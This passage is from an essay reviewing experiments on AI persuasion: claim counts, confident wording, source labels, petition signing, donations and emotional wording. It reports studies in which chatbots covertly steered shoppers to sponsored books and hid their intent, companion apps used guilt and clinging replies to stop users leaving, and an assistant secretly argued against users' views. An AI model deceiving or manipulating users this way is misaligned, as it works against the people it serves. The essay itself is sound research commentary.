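The tie with the debaters is also odd if the number of claims is what matters. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, which implies that the debaters went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The slowed models made 12. At 2.6 pp per doubling, the models should have been more than 3 pp ahead of the coached debaters, but they weren't ahead. The debaters persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they picked better claims or tied them more closely to what the other person had just written.

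People rated their conversation partner lower under the restriction. On 0–100 scales, the perceived strength of the arguments and how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as a sign that the restriction mainly affected information. I find that only partly convincing, because the ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment fell more than half as much as the other two. People may also have rated the arguments as weaker because there were fewer of them.

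The researchers also compared 13 conditions from the first two studies, each a type of human persuader or a version of the AI. Across these conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89), and the share was about the same within the human conditions and within the AI conditions. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

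An R² of 0.89 is high, but the conditions differed in much more than the number of claims. World-champion debaters make more claims than survey workers, but they are also more practised and better prepared. The models' lead over people disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, but this result also calls for caution. If debaters make 3 or 4 claims and unrestricted models make 37, hardly any of their conversations have similar enough numbers of claims to compare, and the adjustment depends heavily on choosing the right curve to relate claims to persuasion.

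### Why a larger number might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims would persuade people better, and say that their data can't choose between them.

The effects of the claims may add up. The resident hears that the charge would cut traffic and becomes a little more favorable to it, then hears that it would clean the air and becomes a little more favorable again.

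Making many claims may also persuade because one of them happens to matter to the listener. Suppose someone doesn't care about traffic or air quality, but her mother depends on the bus, and the chatbot's eleventh claim is that a proposed policy would pay for more buses. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of mattering to her, the chance that at least one of n claims does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37.

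The number of points may also serve as a cue. She infers that anyone with 37 points probably has a good case, much as the teenager thinks better of a cigarette brand when there are twenty reasons under the picture.

It matters a good deal which explanation is right, because only the cue explanation conflicts with the view that models persuade through argument. In the other two, she is responding to what the claims say, and quantity helps because it gives her more to respond to.

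Adding claims could persuade by raising the chance that one of them convinces the reader, or because readers take the number itself as a cue. Both effects would level off as claims are added, the second because few people notice the difference between 30 reasons and 40, so the shape of the curve can't distinguish them. A better test would be to give one group 12 relevant claims and another group the same 12 plus 25 true but useless ones, such as the year the ring road opened. If the useless claims add nearly as much persuasion as relevant ones, readers are using the number of claims as a cue.

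Researchers could separate the other two explanations by looking at how much each person's opinion changes. If the effects of the claims add up, most people should change their opinion somewhat. If a single claim persuades people because it matters to them, many should not change their opinion at all, while others change it a lot. In that case, a model that knew in advance which claim mattered to the resident could also make only that claim and be nearly as persuasive as with all 37.

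Petty and Cacioppo's theory also predicts that cues will influence people less when they have a personal stake, such as residents who drive into the centre every day, and that opinions based on cues will fade sooner. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people months later, the models' effect had not faded faster than that of human persuaders.

The researchers suggest that speed might also matter because long messages arriving at once leave people less opportunity to think of objections. The resident who waits a minute and a half for each short reply has time to remember that the buses don't run after eleven. The restriction changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. Separating them would require two more conditions, one with long messages after a 92-second wait and one with short messages that arrive immediately.

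### Sounding sure

The way a message is presented can persuade people independently of what it says. In an experiment described in UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. It also used more long words (seven letters or more). The researcher interviewed in the article thinks these may have made it seem more authoritative.

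The main evidence on confidence comes from a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In it, 888 people answered ten two-choice questions covering trivia, common false beliefs and forecasts. A fifth of them worked alone. The others chatted about each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, without knowing which. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

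When Claude argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a human did. The rates were 88.6% and 85.1% when the answer was right, and 45.7% and 35.4% when it was wrong.

As a baseline, people working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised accuracy to 82.4% when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

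So Claude was at least as good at leading people to wrong answers as to right ones. That seems to count against the idea that people respond to the strength of arguments, since the case for a wrong answer ought to be weaker. But Claude had less room to improve people's accuracy, because most of them already knew the right answers. Quiz takers also weren't allowed to look anything up, and a made-up reason can seem as strong as a real one to someone who can't check it.

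The quiz takers learned to go along with Claude less often. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question, while compliance with human persuaders stayed level. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. On those, compliance fell by about 1.6 points per question, while the fall on the others was small enough to be chance. Liu and colleagues also looked at people who had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards, these people went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% before. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People who resist a wrong argument probably know more than others, but that should apply to both kinds of persuader, so it is unlikely to explain the difference.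 A confident manner may therefore stop persuading people once they have reason to doubt the persuader.

To see whether confidence explained Claude's lead, the researchers counted three kinds of words. Maximizers express the extreme of a scale ("completely", "totally"), boosters express a high degree ("deeply"), and hedges express doubt ("maybe"). The researchers then did a mediation analysis, multiplying how much more often Claude used maximizers than people did by how much more often quiz takers complied when a persuader used more of them. The product was about 1.5 points, or roughly a fifth of Claude's lead. Boosters and hedges explained no measurable part of the lead.

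Only the first of the two estimates comes from random assignment. The second may arise because persuaders write "absolutely" more often when the quiz taker is already starting to agree. Liu and colleagues add that the count ignores context and that maximizers may be a proxy for some other feature of how models write.

In an analysis that included all the features, only maximizers made a statistically reliable contribution, of 1.4 points. The estimate for the number of words was much larger, at 4.8 points, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Quantity could therefore well have had a larger effect than confidence, even though the paper emphasizes confidence.

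A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, supports the same point. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude, but its overall lead over human persuaders was small enough to be due to chance, although it did beat them when arguing for wrong answers.

The 2026 experiments fit the confidence explanation even less well. The models used fewer maximizers and boosters than the human persuaders, although they also hedged less. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for maximizers, boosters and hedges, the models' lead did not shrink. The two studies used different models and topics, and "definitely" may have more influence in a quiz with two possible answers than in an argument about public policy.

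Word lists are a crude measure of confidence. "Traffic fell by 21% in the first year" contains no maximizer but sounds surer than "traffic will absolutely fall". Precise figures sound certain, so a model that makes more claims will tend to sound more confident too. To separate the effect of confidence from the effect of quantity, researchers could give everyone the same claims, and have the model state them flatly to some people and hedge them for others. The conspiracy experiments offer a partial answer, since the model had no detectable effect without counterevidence, even though nothing restricted how confident it could sound.

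### Arguing with a machine

People may also treat a machine differently from a person, whatever it writes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung on everyday matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. They told some participants that they were chatting with an AI and others that they were chatting with a person. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

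People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. They also changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but don't expect to change a machine's, because they regard its opinions as fixed. Arguing makes people come up with reasons for what they already think, which strengthens their views.

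Tomaino and his colleague tested this explanation by changing the conditions it depends on. The AI's advantage shrank when they told people that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave people the goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when people read a message they couldn't answer. This last result agrees with an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans reported by Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*. Written messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as the work of an AI or a human expert.

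Conversations about conspiracy theories haven't shown the same pattern. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people who held either a conspiracy belief or another belief that most experts reject. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, and the label made no significant difference to either. The label also didn't clearly change how people argued, judging by connecting words in their replies.

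Many participants believed the label. Of those told their partner was an expert, 45% later wrote about the partner as a human being, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The researchers calculated that the data favoured "no effect" by about 518,000 to 1. That ratio somewhat overstates the evidence about the label, because it doesn't test the label alone. It compares a simple model with one that adds six terms for the label, the tone and their combinations.

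The word "expert" might explain the difference from Tomaino's result. If people argue with those they think they can persuade, they may be nearly as reluctant to argue with an expert as with a machine. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a study could do so just by adding a third label, such as "another participant".

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used humbler human labels than Tomaino did and found the opposite effect. Claude Sonnet 4.0 argued with people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19. Some thought they were talking to an AI, others to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points under the AI label and by 13.8 points under the human ones. People considered the AI less neutral, but there was no clear difference in how much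 they had silently argued back.

That gap may be an overestimate. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that their partner was human, but nobody in the AI-label group faced the same test. Those who remained may have been more trusting, and more easily persuaded, than the AI-label group.

People's beliefs about a particular AI also affect how much it persuades them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their party cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and people who read the warning pushed back more. This fits Tomaino's account of why arguing back protects an opinion, even though these people had no more reason than Tomaino's participants to think the machine would change its mind.

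Labelling the source as AI has made messages more persuasive, less persuasive or no different, depending on the topic and on who the alternative source was. But models labelled as human also persuaded people in conversation, so the effect can't depend on people knowing that they are talking to a machine.

The machine source could still explain part of the models' lead over people. In the 2026 experiments, nobody told participants who was writing, but 294 words in under a second is a strong hint that the writer was a machine. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the models down, ratings of how human they seemed rose by 7.5 points. If Tomaino is right, people would then have argued back more, and that would account for some of the 4.2 pp loss in persuasion, rather than the missing claims. Telling half of the people who talk to a slowed model that it is an AI would show how much.

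## The view that emotion, commitment and attachment move people to act

Most people who agree with a cause never do anything for it. Suppose the resident who doubts the congestion charge has a neighbour who has favoured one for years but has never signed a petition. The neighbour already accepts the conclusion that traffic figures support, so according to this view, more figures from a chatbot won't get her to sign. She might sign out of pity for the boy with asthma, because she has just said she would, or because she doesn't want to disappoint someone she has been talking to.

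People who hold this view can accept that facts change opinions. But they object that researchers who only collect 0–100 ratings can't detect whether a message moves people to act, so the strategies that look weak in their experiments might be the ones that do.

### Signing a petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured opinions and actions in the same people. They ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, on 14,779 British adults. A computer assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the welfare of farmed pigs. A model then talked with the person for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign, without revealing that aim. The control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic, such as fluoride or recycling.

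Afterwards, people could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition. The researchers counted only those who finished all of these steps.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The first experiment also included actions that required money or effort. On average, people gave the organization 8p more of a bonus that ranged from 50p to £4. They could also earn it 3p per click, up to 100 clicks, but they made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group. When the researchers left out the petition on child poverty, even that difference could have been due to chance. A short conversation seems to be much better at getting people to do something that takes a minute than something tedious.

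### Eight ways to get a signature

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies from earlier research on persuasion, with about 1,000 people for each.

| Strategy | What the researchers told the model to do | Effect on signing (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
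| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
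| Impact information | Show what one person's action achieves | between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Issue information | Give facts, evidence and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

The issue-information prompt came last, although essentially the same prompt had changed opinions most in the 2025 experiments. This is the best evidence for the view that ranking prompts by how much they change opinions can mislead anyone predicting actions.

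Emotional activation plainly asked the model for an emotional appeal, which no prompt in those earlier experiments had done. It ranked somewhere between fourth and seventh of the eight strategies. Since all eight averaged 19.7 pp, the four without an exact figure must have averaged about 19 pp, so an appeal to empathy and outrage probably did a little better than facts about the issue and a little worse than a plan or a pledge. After the conversation, people rated how strongly they had experienced the effect each strategy was meant to produce, and their ratings generally matched the strategy they had received. The emotional prompt therefore seems to have stirred some feeling, and its middling result is unlikely to be due to the model ignoring its instructions.

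The two best single strategies aren't emotional in the ordinary sense. In one, the chatbot asks the neighbour when she will next be at her computer and whether she could sign then, which gives her neither a reason to support the charge nor a feeling about it. The other, commitment escalation, works on her wish to be consistent. Once she has said that children's health matters to her and that she means to help, not signing would contradict her own words. So the results support the part of the view about commitment somewhat better than the part about emotion.

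The results don't support either part strongly, because the eight strategies differed so little in their effects. The differences across all eight were larger than chance would explain, but with 1,000 people per strategy, a gap of less than roughly 4 percentage points between any two could be luck. Even facts about the issue had about two-thirds of the effect of the combined prompt. Effects on support for the petition varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that getting people to act may not depend on any one technique, and that a campaign's main difficulty may be getting people into a conversation.

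The second experiment changed the strategies, but it also used newer models and replaced two of the petitions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. With the same issue-information prompt, signing rose by about 12 percentage points in the first experiment and 16.2 in the second. The new models and petitions could therefore account for more than half of the increase from 12.8 to 19.7 points.

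Someone who thinks commitment moves people to act could answer that the effect to explain is the 16 percentage points shared by every strategy. All the models were trying to get a signature, and by the end of the conversation the person being asked to sign would have spent seven minutes with a polite partner that seemed to care about the cause. That would make refusing awkward, whatever the partner had said. The control group had discussed fluoride, so their conversation didn't make refusing awkward or bring the petition to mind.

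Much of the effect may come from simply being asked to sign, rather than from emotion, commitment or attachment. Neither experiment included a group in which the model only described the petition and asked once for a signature. If such a model had an effect of 15 percentage points, outrage, pledges and evidence would each add only a few points to the effect of being asked.

### Why opinions and signatures came apart

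In the first experiment, which had 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was only 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. If opinions and actions responded to the same things, the conditions that changed opinions most should also have produced the most signatures.

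These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and the correlation of 0.18 across eight conditions with one from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on signing also hardly varied between conditions, and chance variation obscures such small differences and pulls the correlation towards zero. Because the correlations compare conditions, they don't tell us about individuals. Someone who was persuaded to support a petition during the conversation may well have been more likely to sign it.

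A direct comparison of prompts provides stronger evidence. In the first experiment, the issue-information prompt raised support for the petition nearly three times as much as prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200 (0.20 versus 0.07 standard deviations), but it raised signing only about as much (about 12 versus 13 percentage points). Across conditions, how much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on support (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15 and −0.16).

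The most likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Hackenburg and colleagues separated people who already supported the petition (a rating above 5 on a 7-point scale) from everyone else. Signing rose mainly among the supporters, while opinions moved mainly among the rest. This analysis was exploratory, but the researchers checked that the pattern didn't arise merely because supporters' ratings had no room to rise.

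Suppose that half of 100 residents support the congestion charge and half don't. One chatbot presents traffic figures and raises the doubters' support by 10 points. Average support rises by 5 points, but a doubter who has gone from 30 to 40 still won't sign. A second chatbot focuses on getting people to commit. It changes nobody's opinion, but it raises the share of supporters who sign from 20% to 50%, which adds 15 signatures. A researcher who measured only opinions would conclude that the second chatbot had failed.

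Political scientists call the first task persuasion and the second mobilization. The distinction supports the view, since a mobilizer can succeed with people who don't need another argument about the issue. But a different kind of argument could still move them to act. The neighbour may agree with the charge and still reasonably think that one more signature won't matter. If the chatbot tells her that the council must debate any petition with 5,000 names and that this one has 4,900, she has a reason to sign, even though she has learned nothing about traffic. The issue-information prompt supplied only arguments for a policy, not arguments for signing a petition about it.

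The impact-information prompt in the second experiment was meant to give people reasons for acting. Its effect fell in the same range as that of emotional activation, which appealed to feelings about the cause, so the two effects can't have differed by more than 4.4 percentage points.

### Giving money

The final experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of models with expert humans tested donations. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK and paid them £140 an hour to raise money for Save the Children by text. The firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 competed against the canvassers. Each of 2,888 people talked to a canvasser, to Claude or, in the control group, to a model that discussed a non-political topic. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

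The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pp of the bonus (interval 1.5 to 11.6) compared with the control group, or nearly 7p per person. Claude raised them by 21.3 pp (interval 16.6 to 26.0). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 pp higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more.

People then rated their partner on 14 items covering the same seven strategies as the petition experiment, excluding the combined one. They rated Claude above the canvassers on every item, including those about emotional activation. The largest differences were for implementation intentions (15.0 points), commitment escalation (12.6) and impact information (10.3). Taken at face value, the ratings suggest that a model can outdo professional fundraisers at stirring feelings and securing promises as well as at arguing.

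But the ratings can't show which of these things raised the donations. People who have just given away most of a bonus may remember the whole conversation as moving, informative and full of good reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that the uniformly higher scores may reflect a general sense of having been convinced. People also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, as one would expect if a good overall impression had raised every score.

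The researchers told Claude to use impact information, meaning concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves for the charity. They did not tell it to appeal to people's emotions. So the experiment gives no evidence that emotion persuaded people, and on a plain reading, argument did. Claude was also free to write at its usual length and speed, so the amount it wrote may have helped too.

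The experiment can be read another way, because a fact about impact can also arouse a feeling. If 50p buys a day's food for a hungry child, that is a reason to give 50p, and it is also likely to make the reader feel pity or hope. As Aristotle's account of emotion would predict, the feeling comes with the belief. Because the experiment used only one set of instructions for Claude, it can't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the feeling.

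The experiment offers a modest test of commitment. If donating had led people to see themselves as the sort of person who gives to Save the Children, some of the effect should have lasted. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave them another £1 bonus and the same choice, and could no longer detect an effect of either Claude or the canvassers. They could have missed a small lasting effect, particularly as the original control group had only 341 people, but the conversation did not raise later donations by anything close to the original 21p.

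### Choosing a book

People may feel they ought to sign a petition or give to charity. Models can also redirect shopping, which involves less conscience. In a study by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 American e-book readers each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better suited to the readers than the rest.

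Of the people who used an ordinary search engine with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. The share rose only to 26.8% when people used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. So most of the increase came from the instruction to persuade rather than from the chat format.

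The chatbots used superlatives and emotional language in almost all descriptions of sponsored books and hardly any descriptions of other books, a difference of 96 percentage points. This looks like emotional persuasion. People were no more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of this language, but that isn't much evidence against an effect of emotion, since almost every conversation was full of such language and there was little variation to compare.

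How the chatbot described the other books was a better predictor. People chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot attached warnings and reservations to the alternatives (by an estimated 20.9 percentage points) or described them flatly (18.9 points). Personalization also predicted their choices (11.8 points). The chatbots chose these tactics during the conversations, so the estimates may partly reflect differences between shoppers.

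If criticising the other books caused the choices, the shoppers were responding to information, though the chatbot had selected it against their interest. The chatbots also wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on each of the others, so the amount of text may have mattered here too. The experiment shows how much a chatbot can influence what people do, but it does not support an emotional explanation over the other two.

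Only 22.3% of shoppers whose chatbot openly pushed sponsored books reported any bias. When the researchers added a "Sponsored" label and a warning, the share who chose sponsored books fell to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When they instead told the chatbot to hide its intent, its effect weakened, but 40.7% still chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% reported bias.

Before learning the study's purpose, the shoppers could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. After the researchers explained which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. The chatbots had apparently persuaded most of those who kept their books to choose ones they really wanted.

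### Saying goodbye to a companion

Attachment should matter most in companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer conversation as a kind of friendship or romance. Many of these apps earn more the longer people stay, so they have a commercial reason to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the apps respond to these goodbyes and whether the responses keep people talking.

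De Freitas and colleagues had a language model play the part of a user in 1,200 short conversations on six apps. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used an emotional tactic to delay the departure, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. On Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, none did. They call the tactics manipulative, though whether that is right depends on what counts as manipulation. Four exchanges can't establish much of a bond, so the apps evidently produce these replies before one has formed.

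To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 Americans chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied in one of six ways, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages people then sent | Seconds they stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
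|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the person's arm, in role play | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the person is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A plea that Jessie exists only for the person | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral farewell, so the replies did affect behaviour. But the plea, the clearest appeal to pity and guilt, kept them for the shortest time of the five tactics and made readers much more eager to quit. The hint, "Before you go, I want to say one more thing", worked by far the best, and it offered people information.

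People's ratings of their own feelings fit this interpretation. After the hint, those who felt more curious stayed longer and wrote more. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic but not the extra time, apparently because people wrote back briefly to object. These feelings were not randomly assigned, so the links are only correlations.

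Many people kept writing even though they didn't want to stay. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a tactic. In about 75%, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in about 43% they answered politely. Some comforted Jessie as they left. This is good evidence that social habit can affect what people do even when it doesn't change what they want, an effect that people's ratings on a scale wouldn't show.

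It also suggests a more ordinary explanation for part of the effect. A complaint or an unfinished sentence calls for a reply, even between strangers with no emotion involved, whereas a neutral farewell closes the conversation. To separate this explanation from the emotional one, Jessie would have needed to ask some people an ordinary question, such as whether they had plans for the evening. The setting was also artificial, since the researchers decided when people should say goodbye.

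### Does attachment add anything?

De Freitas and colleagues repeated the test of the hint with 1,160 people, half of whom had talked to Jessie for 5 minutes and half for 15. The hint worked equally well in both groups. That makes sense for curiosity, which doesn't depend on friendship. But the result is little evidence about guilt, because 15 minutes is too short to become attached to anyone. The researchers suggest that appeals to guilt might work better after long or intimate contact.

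A friendly tone doesn't seem to be enough for a chatbot to create attachment, or at least to persuade people through it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warm a chatbot sounded while it tried to change people's confidence in experts. Warmth had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot. People who felt more emotional trust in it changed their views less, while those who trusted its competence more changed their views more. These links were modest, and the study didn't assign levels of trust at random, but the results count against the idea that a chatbot persuades people by befriending them.

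The longest test lasted eight weeks. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*) gave people an AI assistant for everyday use. For 1,422 of the 3,160 participants, it covertly argued against their position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 21 percentage points.

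If two months of familiarity made people much easier to persuade, the covert assistant should have done better than that. But it may rarely have had a chance to argue its case, since few people discuss universal basic income with an assistant while planning meals or writing emails. The study also measured opinions, not actions, and the assistant was a tool rather than a confidant. Someone who has told a companion about her divorce every evening for a year might well sign a petition because it asked her to, even if its views on the subject had never impressed her.

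## Whether emotional wording makes a message more persuasive

A chatbot could tell a resident that a congestion charge would cut traffic outside the primary school by a fifth. It could instead say that the charge would finally spare the children a fifth of the filthy traffic that thunders past their playground. Both versions make the same claim, but only the second is worded to make her angry or sorry. If emotional wording is persuasive in itself, the second version should persuade her more.

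Testing whether emotional wording makes a message more persuasive requires experiments that change the wording and keep the content the same. Comparing prompts can't settle the question, because a prompt changes a message's content as well as its wording. How much emotional language models use, by default or on request, is also a separate question from how it affects readers. A model might avoid emotional language that would have worked, or use plenty of it to no effect.

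### What models write by default

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in everyday conversations. They took 40 questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated things. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, discussed the questions in 6,000 simulated conversations, with a language model playing the user. The researchers told the answering model to be persuasive in some conversations and gave it almost no instructions in the rest. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also labelled the replies with techniques from a list of 40. For comparison, the researchers labelled 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same questions.

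When models were not told to persuade, they used logical appeals in 68.9% of their turns, while people used them in 22.6% of comments. People appealed to negative emotions such as fear or guilt more often than models did, by 10.3 percentage points, and also cited the experience of non-experts more often.

But the models offered encouragement more often than people did, by about 9 points. In conversations about mental health, they did so in 53.1% of turns, compared with 19.6% across all topics, and they also gave more compliments and affirmation. So the emotion these models used was mostly warm. Qwen3 appealed to positive emotions far more than the average model, and Claude Sonnet 4 relied more on logic and evidence, which suggests that the balance between emotion and argument depends partly on how developers train their models.

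When the researchers told the models to persuade and let them choose their own methods, the models mainly argued more. Logical appeals rose to 77.4% of turns, and framing, or presenting a matter in a favourable light, rose by 18.4 points. Invitations to reflect, which encourage the user to think independently, fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%.

These figures measure writing style, not attempts to change anyone's mind. All but three of 7,657 model turns contained at least one "persuasive technique", because giving reasons counts as a logical appeal even when the user only asked how rainbows form. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because people upvote Reddit comments for being funny or blunt as well as for being helpful. The most popular comments may therefore contain less reasoning than people would offer in a conversation.

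*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) used a more demanding human comparison. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any comment that changes it. The researchers had three models reply to the forum's political and social posts, then compared the replies with human comments that had earned a delta. They drew on philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, in which people reach agreement by building shared knowledge, trust and mutual understanding. Software scored each text for nine social purposes, such as conveying knowledge, expressing trust or offering support.

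Nearly every model reply expressed trust in the person's judgement, often by opening with the phrase in the paper's title. Model replies had about six and a half times the odds of offering support that successful human comments had, but 47% lower odds of conveying knowledge. Among the human comments, conveying knowledge was the purpose most strongly linked to earning a delta.

The lack of knowledge seems to contradict the audit, in which models gave evidence more often than people did. One reason may be that comments that change someone's mind contain more information than comments that are merely popular. Another may be that Dönmez and Falenska tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, which date from 2023 and know much less than current models. Both studies found that models write warmly, so models seem to have developed this habit before the habit of supplying evidence.

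### What models write on request

In *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues compared texts by 12 models, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the newest. The researchers told the models to argue about subjects such as abortion and the death penalty using "emotional arguments", "rational arguments" or arguments of no specified type. They then used a program to calculate the percentage of words in each text that belonged to categories such as sadness, certainty or causation.

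The emotional instruction produced more emotional words, as expected, but surprisingly it also produced more of the words that the program counts as signs of thinking. In nearly every category of these words, it produced more than the rational instruction did. The main exception was words about causes, which most models used more under the rational or plain instruction. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues conclude that emotional prompts can still lead to complex rational arguments.

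A simpler explanation is that the program counts words associated with reasoning, even when the text contains no reasoning. "Think how you would feel if you knew your own child was breathing this" includes "think" and "knew" but gives no evidence that the charge would help. Word counts can also mislead about emotion. The plain instruction often produced the most angry words, but a text about the death penalty may need violent words just to describe its subject.

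With the plain instruction, the models wrote more like they did with the rational instruction than with the emotional one, which agrees with the audit. But the emotional and rational prompts also described the reader's gender and personality, and the plain prompt didn't, so comparing them with it doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

Four researchers also read 517 of the emotional and rational texts. The rational texts relied mostly on authorities and on what other people do. The emotional texts appealed even more often to what other people do, and also appealed more often to friendship and the reader's past commitments. So asking for emotion changed the reasons the models gave as well as the tone. Even if readers found the emotional texts more persuasive, the wording might not be the cause.

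The content changes less when a model rewrites an existing argument. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to add a particular emotion to short arguments without changing the premises or the conclusion. Human judges found that the rewrites were more emotional in 94% of cases and kept the original reasoning in 89%. But in 74% of cases, the judges saw a different emotion from the one requested.

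Emotional wording also often fails to make readers feel an emotion. In the main experiment, models rewrote 800 of the 1,000 arguments to stir an emotion, but readers reported feeling one for only about half of the 1,000.

### Judging an argument and changing one's mind

Most experiments on emotional wording ask people how convincing they find a text, which doesn't show whether it changed their opinion. The resident may call the case for the charge convincing and still oppose the charge because she can't get to work without her car. If she already supported the charge, she could give the message the highest rating without changing her opinion. She could also dismiss the asthma story as manipulative but view the charge more favourably the next day.

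Asking people to rate an argument may also make them read more critically and notice faults, including obvious emotional appeals, that they might miss when reading for their own purposes. Their ratings could therefore understate the effect of emotional wording. The ratings could also overstate it if readers give vivid writing high marks without changing their opinions.

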